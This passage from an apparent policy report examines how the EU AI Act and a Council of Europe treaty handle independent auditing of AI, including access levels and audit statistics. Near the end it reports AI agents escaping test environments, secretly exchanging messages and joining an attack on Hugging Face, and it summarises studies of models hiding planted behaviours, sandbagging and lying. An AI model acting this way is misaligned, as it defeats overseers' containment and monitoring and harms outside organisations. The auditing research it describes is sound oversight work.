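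The body may also require more evidence or further tests. If the company's tests do not satisfy it, it "shall itself directly carry out adequate tests, as appropriate". For example, it might photograph volunteers in poor light and count how often the system mistakes them for someone on the banned list.

The body can examine the trained model and its relevant parameters (the numbers the model learned in training) only if this is necessary to assess conformity and only after it has exhausted "all other reasonable means" and found them insufficient. It must also make a reasoned request. Access is subject to EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets.

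This is far more definite than the treaty's reference to "aspects" of a system, but leaving access to the model until last has a drawback. A body that finds nothing suspicious in the documents and tests has little basis for asking to see the model, even if only the model would reveal the fault. The company can also argue that some reasonable means remain untried, and the Annex does not specify who decides. In practice the body has considerable leverage, because the company needs its certificate. If the body refuses the certificate, it must give detailed reasons, and if the training data caused the failure, the company must retrain the system before applying again.

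The body still has access after it issues the certificate. The company must let it into the premises where design, development and testing take place, and must report planned changes that could affect compliance. The body carries out periodic audits, may run more tests and gives the company a report. The Annex does not require the body or the company to publish the report.

### The independence of notified bodies

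The Act is also more precise than the treaty about independence. Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, of that provider's competitors and of anyone else in the supply chain with an economic interest in the system. The body, its top managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, or represent those who are. The body may still use an assessed system that it needs for its own operations.

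Article 31 specifically names consultancy as a conflict of interest, so a firm that sold the stadium company advice on its training data could not certify the resulting system. A certifying body must also have enough permanent staff with relevant technical and legal knowledge, carry liability insurance and keep what it learns confidential. The provider may still choose the body and pay its fees.

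The omnibus allows bodies that already certify products such as medical devices to assess AI in those products if they have shown that they meet the main rules on independence and competence. They must still apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

### Public authorities with powers of inspection

Market surveillance authorities can examine any high-risk system on their national market, including those that providers have assessed themselves. Under Article 74, the provider must give them full access to its documentation and data sets, as far as their tasks require. General EU product law also lets them make unannounced inspections.

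Article 74(13), as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, sets two conditions for access to source code. The authority must need the code to assess conformity, and checks based on the provider's data and documentation must have been "exhausted or proved insufficient". This is slightly easier to satisfy than Annex VII, which requires that the checks be both exhausted and insufficient. The article mentions only source code, but a machine-learning system's behaviour comes mostly from its parameters, so an authority could read every line of the code without learning why the system flags seasonal workers. It could instead use general product law, which allows authorities to take samples of a product and reverse-engineer them, though nobody has yet established how well this works for a model on a company's servers.

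The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, has also had exclusive responsibility for some AI systems since the omnibus. These are mainly systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and those built into very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and the courts. The AI Office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order a company to give access to its system and explain it. If the company refuses to submit, daily penalties can reach 5% of its average daily turnover.

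The AI Office may also appoint "independent external experts and auditors" to help it monitor these systems. This resembles the sentence about auditors in the treaty's explanatory report, but the AI Office decides whether to appoint any. Article 69 similarly lets national authorities call on the EU's scientific panel of independent AI experts, sometimes for a fee.

Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, have weaker powers under Article 77. The original text let them request the documentation required by the Act. The omnibus instead requires them to go through the market surveillance authority, which must give them the material they need and ask the provider or user for it if necessary. They keep any powers they have under other laws. If the documents do not show whether someone has infringed fundamental rights, they can also ask the authority to organise a technical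 test of the system, and the authority must involve them closely. They can therefore trigger a test by someone other than the provider, but they cannot choose the method or carry out the test alone.

### General-purpose models and the Commission's experts

No notified body checks a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, before its release. The Act places the strictest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which are presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires these providers to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. They must also evaluate their models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, but the article does not mention outside evaluators.

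Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model if the information it has requested is not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and may demand access to the model, including its source code.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows this access to extend to the model's weights (its learned parameters), the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The company may not impose limits that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation", and the European Commission may require it to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, but the Commission, unlike a notified body, does not have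 to treat access to the weights as a last resort.

The Commission also chooses the experts. It can hold an open call, keep a standing list, use public procurement or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Most of the panel's members work in academia, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. The Commission must judge an expert's independence by considering shared ownership, management, staff or resources, previous appointments by the Commission, and contracts with the provider or any of its rivals over at least the previous 12 months. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert. A strict ban on past contracts could exclude many of the people who know how to test frontier models, because the companies that make the models are obvious customers for that work. The provider may object to an expert but cannot veto one.

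If a provider refuses access, Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

About 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety earlier in 2026, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. With a safety staff of that size, the office would probably need outside experts to evaluate several frontier models at once.

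### External evaluators in the Code of Practice

The July 2025 Code of Practice gives outside evaluators a more regular role. Providers can follow this voluntary code to show that they meet the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes.

Under the Code, a signatory with a systemic-risk model agrees to have qualified, independent external evaluators test the model, in addition to running its own tests. The signatory may go without external evaluators if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed a full risk assessment. It may also go without them if an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, finds no one qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether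 the model's risks are acceptable.

Both exceptions rely heavily on the company's judgement. Under the first, the company itself compares its model with the earlier one, using benchmark scores and what it knows about their differences. The second depends on who counts as qualified, so a company with high standards could reject every applicant. To address this, the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a draft system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Companies do not yet have a final version.

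The Code also covers testing after release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the company promises to give enough independent evaluators free access to its most advanced versions of the model, including versions with few safety restrictions. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too. The company publishes its criteria for choosing evaluators and may not train on their inputs and outputs without consent. It also promises not to retaliate against researchers who test in good faith and meet conditions such as handling sensitive data responsibly and not disrupting the service. It can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days.

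These promises do not apply to a provider that never signed the Code or that withdraws from it. Such a provider must still comply with Article 55, but may try to persuade the AI Office that its own evaluations are good enough.

### When the rules apply

The omnibus postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. In recital 2 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council attributed the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements.

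| Rules | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |

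Providers of general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Other high-risk systems already on the market when their rules begin to apply need to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A privately used hiring tool from early 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules indefinitely if its design stays much the same.

If the treaty entered into force on 1 April 2027, its earliest possible date, the postponement would leave the EU bound by the duty to require testing eight months before the AI Act's testing rules applied to any Annex III system. For older public-sector systems, the gap could exceed three years. The EU could argue that data protection law already requires impact assessments for risky uses of personal data, or that the words "where appropriate" allow a phased start. The first argument is only partly convincing, because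 an impact assessment can be completed on paper without anyone running the system.

### The first inquiries and the research exemption

The Commission has begun to use its powers over general-purpose models, but so far it has publicly confirmed only requests for information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August 2026. It asked leading developers about security, safety and copyright.

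Two incidents gave the inquiries more urgency. During the summer, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but that the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", so the Commission is already asking about the companies' use of outside evaluators.

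Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). No demand for access to a model under Article 92 has been reported.

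The companies may have a defence in Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development on models before their release. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) points out that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test. The Act defines real-world testing as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data. A company that meant to contain its agent can argue that it was not conducting such a test, regardless of how much damage the agent did outside.

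People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument is easier to make if the company was already selling the model, because the exemption covers only work before release. For an unreleased model, the Commission would have to show that the company's duties for its existing models covered tests of the new one, or that an escape turns a laboratory test into a real-world one. Some lawmakers and legal experts are asking whether the EU should amend the Act instead.

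The treaty's research exclusion instead ends where testing could interfere with human rights, whether or not the company planned real-world testing. A break-in that exposed people's personal data would probably fall outside the exclusion. If the AI Act did not apply, the EU would have to meet its treaty obligations through another law, such as data protection law. It could also point to the limits of its declaration on private companies.

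### The benefits agency's tool

Suppose the benefits agency that buys the fraud-scoring tool is in an EU member state. The tool almost certainly counts as high-risk, because Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to assess whether people are entitled to essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. Because a caseworker decides whether to suspend payment, the company might invoke an exception in Article 6 for systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment. But the exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, and scoring claimants for fraud based on their personal circumstances is very likely profiling.

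Benefits are among the seven areas that use internal control, so the company would assess its own tool. Article 10 would make the problem with seasonal workers harder to overlook, because it requires the data sets to reflect the geographical and behavioural setting in which the tool will operate, as far as its purpose requires. A test using only another country's claims would be difficult to defend. But only the company would have to check the tool before the sale. The agency must also assess the tool's impact on fundamental rights and notify the market surveillance authority of the results, but it can do this by filling in a questionnaire, without access to the model.

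Outsiders could examine the tool later through public authorities. After a series of complaints, the market surveillance authority could demand the training data and, if that was not enough, the source code. An equality body could obtain the documents from the authority and ask for a technical test. The authority could bring in a member of the scientific panel, who would be the first independent expert to examine the tool under the Act. If the tool ran on another company's general-purpose model and the authority could not get the information it needed, the AI Office would have to supply any information it considered relevant within 30 days. These rules would also cover a supplier abroad, because the Act applies to anyone who places a system on the EU market.

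All of these steps are optional, so quite possibly no independent auditor would ever see the tool. The Act gives auditors no right to access just by asking the company. They would need an invitation, an appointment by an authority or an audit clause in the agency's contract. The company and the agency would also have until 2 August 2030 to comply if the company put the tool on the market before 2 December 2027 and did not change its design significantly.

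### The case for and against self-assessment

The main objection to internal control is that the company that profits from a sale also decides whether the product is fit to sell. It chooses the thresholds for its own tests and writes the documents that an authority later reads. It may also decide that its system falls under an exception and is not high-risk, though it must record its reasons. The authorities can correct a bad assessment, but usually only after the system is in use.

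There are also good arguments against requiring outside assessment. A provider knows its system better than an outside assessor does, and a notified body might spend most of its time learning what the developers could have told it. Assessment costs money, which would burden a small company more than a large one, and the provider would have to pay again after each substantial modification. A certificate can create false confidence if the assessor checked little more than the paperwork.

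The shortage of qualified bodies is probably the most persuasive reason for limiting third-party assessment for now. Recital 125 of the Act limits it "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers have mostly worked on product safety, which involves different risks. The delays behind the omnibus support this reason. If every hiring, education and benefits tool had needed a certificate in August 2026, many providers would have had no qualified body to issue one.

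However, that is a reason to phase in outside assessment, and it applies to some systems more than others. A member state has far fewer benefits agencies than employers, and checking a tool that can stop thousands of people's income seems a better use of scarce assessors than checking most other software. The Act already treats police biometrics similarly. Where no harmonised standard covers the system, a public authority assesses it instead of a private certifier.

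Article 43(6) lets the Commission move systems in the other seven areas to the notified-body route without new legislation. The European Parliament or the Council can block the move by objecting within three months, a period they can extend to six. Before acting, the Commission must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. It will have little evidence about internal control until providers have assessed some systems under the rules that start in December 2027.

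## Kinds of access and what each lets an auditor find

The treaty's explanatory report mentions access to "aspects of artificial intelligence systems" but gives no examples. Under the EU's AI Act, a notified body may examine the trained model only as a last resort. Whether that restriction makes sense depends on what an auditor can learn from each kind of access.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) divides access into four kinds. Black-box, grey-box and white-box access give an auditor increasing access to the system itself. Outside-the-box access covers material about the system, and an auditor can have it with or without the others.

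### The four kinds of access

With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a system and see its outputs, as any user of a chatbot can. Most current outside evaluations work this way, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). An auditor of a benefits agency's fraud-scoring tool could submit two invented claims that differ only in the claimant's nationality and compare the scores. The auditor can't see the reasons for a score or the system's separate parts. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, for example, the auditor can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it.

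Grey-box access adds some internal information, often the probabilities behind an output. Suppose a language model answers "no" to two questions. The probabilities might show that "yes" had a 0.1% chance for one question and a 10% chance for the other. An auditor with only the answers would have to ask each question many times to notice the difference. An auditor with grey-box access still can't see how the model arrived at those probabilities.

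White-box access covers the whole model, so the auditor can read its weights, inspect the intermediate values it computes for a given input (its activations) and retrain it. The auditor can also calculate gradients, which measure how a small change to an input would alter the output. Gradients indicate which changes push the model towards a failure, so the auditor can search for failures with much less guesswork.

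Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations and look for flattery. A white-box auditor can also check whether the model's activations register that a user is conservative or liberal. If they don't, the model can hardly tailor its answers to the user's politics. If they do, the auditor still has to find out whether the model uses that information. Reading the weights of a scoring formula that has only thirty may tell an auditor everything they need to know, but researchers can't yet work out thoroughly how a large language model uses information from its weights and activations.

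Outside-the-box access can include training data, source code, documentation, internal test results and details of how people use the system. It helps an auditor trace faults to their origin and decide what to test. For example, researchers who examined widely used training data sets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes how Facebook's ranking algorithm, around 2017, amplified emotional content by giving emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and an auditor who had seen the ranking objective might have questioned it earlier.

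An auditor cannot tell from such material how the finished system behaves. Two models trained on the same data can have different error rates for the same group of people, because error rates also depend on design, settings and chance.

Researchers use these labels differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for what an organisation holds when it runs someone else's model, such as logs, prompts and records of the system's actions. The benefits agency would have grey-box access in this sense without seeing a probability. Other researchers count some kinds of retraining as grey-box. A contract that promises an auditor "grey-box access" could therefore lead to a dispute, and it would be safer to list what the auditor will receive.

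### Time, safeguards and permission to retrain

Auditors with the same kind of access to a model can find different things if they have different amounts of time and information. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats time and information as separate from access to the model. The EU's Code of Practice regards at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators who have only one to three weeks can often find only obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Auditors also need time to read any extra documents they receive.

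What an auditor can find also depends on which version of the system they test. Developers usually train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests and add filters that check what goes in and out. Testing with these safeguards on measures what an ordinary user can get from the system, while testing with them off measures what the model could do if someone got around them. An auditor who sees only the protected version may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. Access to the model's written reasoning can help the auditor tell the two apart, and testing copies saved at different points in training can show when an ability appeared.

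Permission to retrain a model matters because safety training can suppress an ability without removing it. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports that retraining was especially effective at restoring suppressed abilities. Testing by retraining is most relevant for models that customers can retrain or whose weights might leak. It would rarely be worth the effort for the benefits agency's tool.

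Charnock and colleagues combine these terms into three levels. The lowest gives auditors black-box access to the model, including versions without safeguards, and basic information about it. They consider this level the minimum under the Code and suitable for minor updates. The middle level adds output probabilities and the ability to retrain the model on the auditor's own data. The highest adds full white-box access and the developer's complete test reports. They would reserve it mainly for models much more capable than earlier ones.

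### How many random tests are enough?

An auditor with black-box access may run thousands of tests and find no failures. How reassuring this is depends on the number of tests. Suppose the system fails in a proportion p of cases, and the auditor draws n cases at random. Each case passes with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor can exclude a failure rate of p or more with 95% confidence if a system that bad would produce a clean run at most 5% of the time:

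(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives the number of tests:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The numerator is about −3 and, when p is small, the denominator is about −p, so the auditor needs roughly 3/p test queries. Excluding a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 queries, and excluding a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

Rare failures can matter a great deal in a system that handles many cases. A tool that scores a million claims a year and fails on one in 100,000 will fail about ten times a year. An auditor who ran 3,000 random tests would have about a 3% chance of seeing such a failure. A 95% chance would take about 300,000 tests, or 300 days if the company limits the auditor to 1,000 queries a day.

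The result also applies only to the whole group the auditor sampled. If seasonal workers make up 2% of claimants, a random sample of 3,000 claims will include about 60 of theirs. Sixty clean results rule out only failure rates above about 5% among seasonal workers. The auditor could fix this by drawing 3,000 claims from seasonal workers alone.

Targeted testing can be much more effective than random testing when the aim is to find a fault rather than estimate a rate. Someone might, for example, tamper with the tool so that any claim containing a certain eight-letter code gets a score of zero. A random string of eight letters would match the code about once in 209 billion tries, so random testing has almost no chance of finding the fault. An auditor who can read the source code or examine the model's internal values has a better chance. Cen and Alur point out that even without such access,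 an auditor who chooses each query based on earlier answers will detect more violations at the same false-alarm rate.

One reproducible failure proves that a fault exists, however the auditor found it. A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret, because the formula assumes randomly drawn cases and the auditor did not choose them that way.

The formula also fails if the test cases differ from real use. Even 300,000 clean results on another country's claims would not rule out frequent errors on this country's claims. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test and stress that the auditor must assume something about where the inputs come from. Casper and colleagues argue that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

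The auditor must also be able to recognise a failure. The agency usually learns whether a claim was fraudulent only if a caseworker investigates it, and caseworkers investigate claims that score above 80. The files therefore don't record missed fraud in low-scoring claims. To measure it, the agency would also have to investigate a random sample of those claims.

### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues think black-box access is too weak for rigorous audits. A system can receive far more inputs than anyone can test, so the results depend heavily on which ones the auditor thinks to try. A developer who knows the tests can train the system to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Black-box methods for explaining a decision often mislead and give developers little help in fixing a problem. Casper and colleagues also note that researchers first developed several of the most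 effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 as white-box attacks on openly available models, whose internals they could inspect, and then tried them on the closed models.

Cen and Alur call black-box access the necessary minimum, mainly because it produces evidence about the actual system, whereas training data and design documents are compatible with many different systems. They compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car. Black-box tests also reveal less of a company's technology, and auditors can use the same test on competing products, repeat it after a redesign and try situations that have not yet occurred. They accept that such tests are not always sufficient, because auditors can't use them to learn what the developers intended or whether the developers followed good practice.

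The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Casper and colleagues do not propose abandoning black-box tests, and Cen and Alur would add deeper access where the question requires it. Their different views of training data are also compatible, because the data may be poor evidence of how a system behaves but still an excellent guide to what an auditor should test.

The two papers do differ on how much access auditors should get by default. Cen and Alur want procedures that work for large numbers of systems, and think full access to the development process is often unnecessary. Casper and colleagues want auditors to get deeper access when a system requires more scrutiny. A regulator with 5,000 hiring tools to check has good reason to follow Cen and Alur. The case for Casper and colleagues' approach is stronger for a few frontier models that could cause large-scale harm, since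 a rare failure could do far more damage and the cost of each audit is less of a concern.

Researchers also disagree about whether black-box results can be trusted. Cen and Alur write that these results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. This is too strong, because a company could recognise the auditor's account and send its queries to a better-behaved model. Casper and colleagues have the better argument on this point, and Cen and Alur themselves list protection against manipulation among the unsolved problems.

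Cen and Alur argue that the burden of proof affects how much access a company will give. A company benefits from handing over as little as possible when the law presumes that its system complies until an auditor proves otherwise, but it has a reason to open its files if it must prove compliance itself. A government that cannot agree on a detailed list of access rights could therefore still improve access by requiring companies to prove compliance.

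### Audits based on incomplete records

Auditors of public bodies often receive records instead of access to a model. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined a fraud-detection algorithm for childcare benefits using only counts of its right and wrong decisions for men and women. In 2023 the French group La Quadrature du Net could not query the family allowance fund's algorithm, so it built a replica and tested it on invented claimants.

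Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) describe both cases in *Access Denied* and measure how much such limits can distort an audit. They used records of 25,835 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia and survey data on 221,702 low-income residents of New York. They trained a model on 70% of each data set, to predict reoffending in Georgia and public health insurance in New York. They then used the remaining 30% to audit the model for racial disparities, and repeated the process over 100 random splits. They also created versions with much larger disparities.

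The researchers then simulated three levels of access. At the most restricted level, the auditor received only totals of right and wrong predictions for each group. At the next, the auditor had individual records and the model's predictions for them. At the last level, the auditor had individual records without predictions and had to train a replica of the model. For each level, the researchers checked how often the estimated disparity fell within the 95% range of an audit with complete data.

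The group totals were surprisingly reliable, even after the researchers added random noise to protect privacy, unless the sample was small or the noise extreme. But an auditor can use totals to answer only the questions they thought to ask in advance.

Individual records offer more flexibility and more ways to go wrong:

| Problem with the records | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| 70% fewer records | Share of estimates within the benchmark range fell from 100% to 68% |
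| Only 1,000 parole records | Over 10% of samples pointed to the wrong racial group, when the true gap was 7 percentage points |
| Only 500 parole records | 25% of samples pointed to the wrong group |
| Weakest predictors missing | Unreliable after 2 to 3 were missing (insurance) or 5 to 7 (parole) |
| 1% of key values missing, for the disadvantaged group only | 72% of estimates within range with the model's predictions, 25% with a replica |
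| Artificial records in place of real ones | Under 1% of estimates within range when the disparity was large |

An estimate outside the range does not always lead to a wrong conclusion. With complete data and a reasonable sample, Zaccour and colleagues found serious misreadings very unlikely. Missing predictors are more dangerous, because the auditor may not know that the model uses them. Artificial records, generated by computer to resemble real ones, consistently made disparities look smaller than they were, so an agency could supply such records in good faith and still be wrongly cleared.

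These were fairly easy audits, with two racial groups, yes-or-no predictions and known outcomes. An auditor comparing older migrant women with younger ones, for example, would need many more records. The replica method also depends on knowing the type and setup of the agency's model, which a secretive agency is unlikely to disclose.

### Experiments that vary access to the model

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, studied the question that Cen had raised two years earlier. They trained neural networks as auditors and varied how deeply the networks could access a model, how much data they had and how large they were.

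In one experiment, the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, across 1,650 small models. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for the larger auditing networks, on a scale from 0 to 1. Seeing more of the model's internals cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because an auditor can measure this gap from the model's outputs alone.

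Another experiment found the opposite. The auditor had to spot when a developer had secretly swapped a model's answer for its answer to a different input. When the auditor saw only yes-or-no answers, it did no better than chance, and neither more queries nor a larger network helped. It did better when it could see the raw score behind each answer, and better still with access to the model's inner layers, since a full set of matching internal values is much harder to fake than an answer.

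Goyal and colleagues also tried to detect lies told by four openly available language models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the auditor scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts but no view of the inner layers. It scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and a view of one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and a view of one layer. Seeing more layers added almost nothing on average. However, the fully equipped auditors scored only 0.67 on kinds of lie they had not trained on, and deeper access lowered their scores on some of these.

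Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and computing power can sometimes replace one another, while Charnock and colleagues doubt that different aspects of access can substitute for one another. Both can be right, because in the group-gap and swapping experiments, more data made up for shallow access when the auditor was measuring a gap between groups, but no amount of data exposed the swapped answers. These experiments used very small models, so their exact numbers may not carry over to commercial systems.

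More access does not always produce a better audit. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, in 56 language models and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI agent then investigated each model with various tools. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box one that used a second language model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. White-box tools helped with some models, made almost no difference with others, and in one case lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

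The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and it often failed to use evidence from the white-box tools. A stronger investigator might do better with them. The best-performing tool also required the auditor to bypass the normal chat format, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. The usefulness of "black-box access" can therefore depend on how much control it gives the auditor.

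A system may also behave differently under test than in use. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, asked a team of auditors to work out which of five models were hiding their abilities. The team judged one model correctly without permission to retrain the models and two with it, which was still worse than chance. Retraining exposed a model the team had missed, but it also improved some honest models, which made them look suspicious. The study covered only five models and one team, so it is weak evidence about how much retraining helps, but it is better evidence that auditors with deep access can still be wrong.

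### Checking that the tested system is the one in use

An audit has little value if the company submits one system for testing and runs another. This can happen without bad faith. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change significantly during a 20-day evaluation before release. Suppliers may also swap models to save money. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier study in which a third of the services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed from the original model's.

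The auditor can start with the version record, which should list each release, its date and everything that affects the result. For the fraud-scoring tool, this includes the model file, how the software prepares each claim and the threshold of 80. If the agency lowers the threshold to 70, many more families lose their payments even though the model hasn't changed. The record also helps a regulator decide whether a change is significant enough to require a new test under the treaty.

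The auditor can compare the cryptographic hash of the model file it tested with the hash of the file on the agency's server. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one weight will almost certainly change it. If the hashes match, the two files contain the same model. But someone has to calculate the hash from the file that is actually running, because a dishonest supplier could send the agency the hash of the approved file instead.

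One proposal is to link the hashes to individual answers. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system in which the supplier records hashes of the model's intermediate values for every request. The customer can later choose part of the calculation, repeat it on protected hardware and compare the results, which would differ if the supplier had substituted another model.

In a simpler check, the auditor picks past claims at random from the agency's logs, runs them through the tested copy and compares the scores with those that caseworkers saw. A scoring tool should normally give the same score to the same claim. If about 300 decisions all match, the auditor can be 95% confident, by the formula for random tests, that fewer than 1% of all decisions would differ. The auditor should choose the claims, because the supplier might choose ones sure to match.

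Language models are harder to check in this way because the same model can answer the same question differently each time, so the auditor has to compare patterns across many answers. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a test of whether services that resell access to other companies' models supply the model they claim to. The test sends five prompts 50 times each and compares the answers with a stored reference. In trials of all 240 possible substitutions among 16 models, the average results clearly separated honest services from those that substituted another model.

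A stored reference becomes outdated when the provider updates its model. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) therefore recommends collecting reference answers at the same time as the answers under audit, and rerunning the audit if the provider updates the model partway through. This takes more queries and requires access to a genuine copy of the model, which an auditor may have to get from the developer.

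### Choosing access for the benefits agency's tool

Before choosing what kind of access to use, the auditor has to turn each concern into a claim that evidence could support or refute. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) gives the example of an image classifier that must keep a required accuracy when the images contain a specified amount of noise. For the fraud-scoring tool, a similar claim might be that misspelling an address never changes the score by more than two points.

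| Question | Access to start with | What the auditor can establish | When to go deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Complete past claims with scores, outcomes and claimants' groups; black-box queries | Whether the tool wrongly flags some groups more often, and whether changing only nationality moves the score | If there is a gap and the company disputes its cause, examine the training data and the model's internal values |
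| Accuracy | Black-box queries on a random sample of the agency's own claims, including low-scoring claims that caseworkers investigate for the audit | How often the tool is wrong about the people it actually scores | If errors cluster among seasonal workers, for example, examine the training data and the company's own test results |
| Security | White-box access, source code and access logs | Whether small changes can hide a fraudulent claim, and whether outsiders could reach personal data | Try the suspected weakness on the installed system, with the agency's permission |

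The agency already holds much of what the auditor needs for the questions on discrimination and accuracy, apart from permission to query the tool. It may lack some data, since many agencies do not record claimants' ethnicity. For security, the auditor depends far more on the company. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) similarly points out that internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outsiders often see real-world behaviour that controlled tests miss.

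The AI Act's rule of leaving the model until last therefore works quite well for discrimination audits if the records are complete, but poorly for security audits, because a deliberately hidden fault may be visible only in the model.

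## What outside evaluators of frontier models have been given

The developer of a frontier model usually decides which outsiders may examine it, for how long and on what terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes most arrangements for sharing non-public information as one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Under these contracts, developers can heavily influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. After several security incidents in the summer of 2026, companies and evaluators published accounts of what had gone wrong, which revealed more of these terms.

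### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether models can exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI then let METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in detail.

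On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for METR to investigate: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together and whether the benchmark had contributed. OpenAI asked for the question about the benchmark. The other six resemble questions METR had earlier proposed for such investigations.

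OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. This left out the unauthorised message boards that agents had used in training since May and a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. METR agreed not to assess how far the intrusion had gone, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned remedies would help. The investigation also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers in future investigations to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies address the cause, which METR accepts could take weeks or months.

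Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the work. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in all. They received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, with the agents' raw written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

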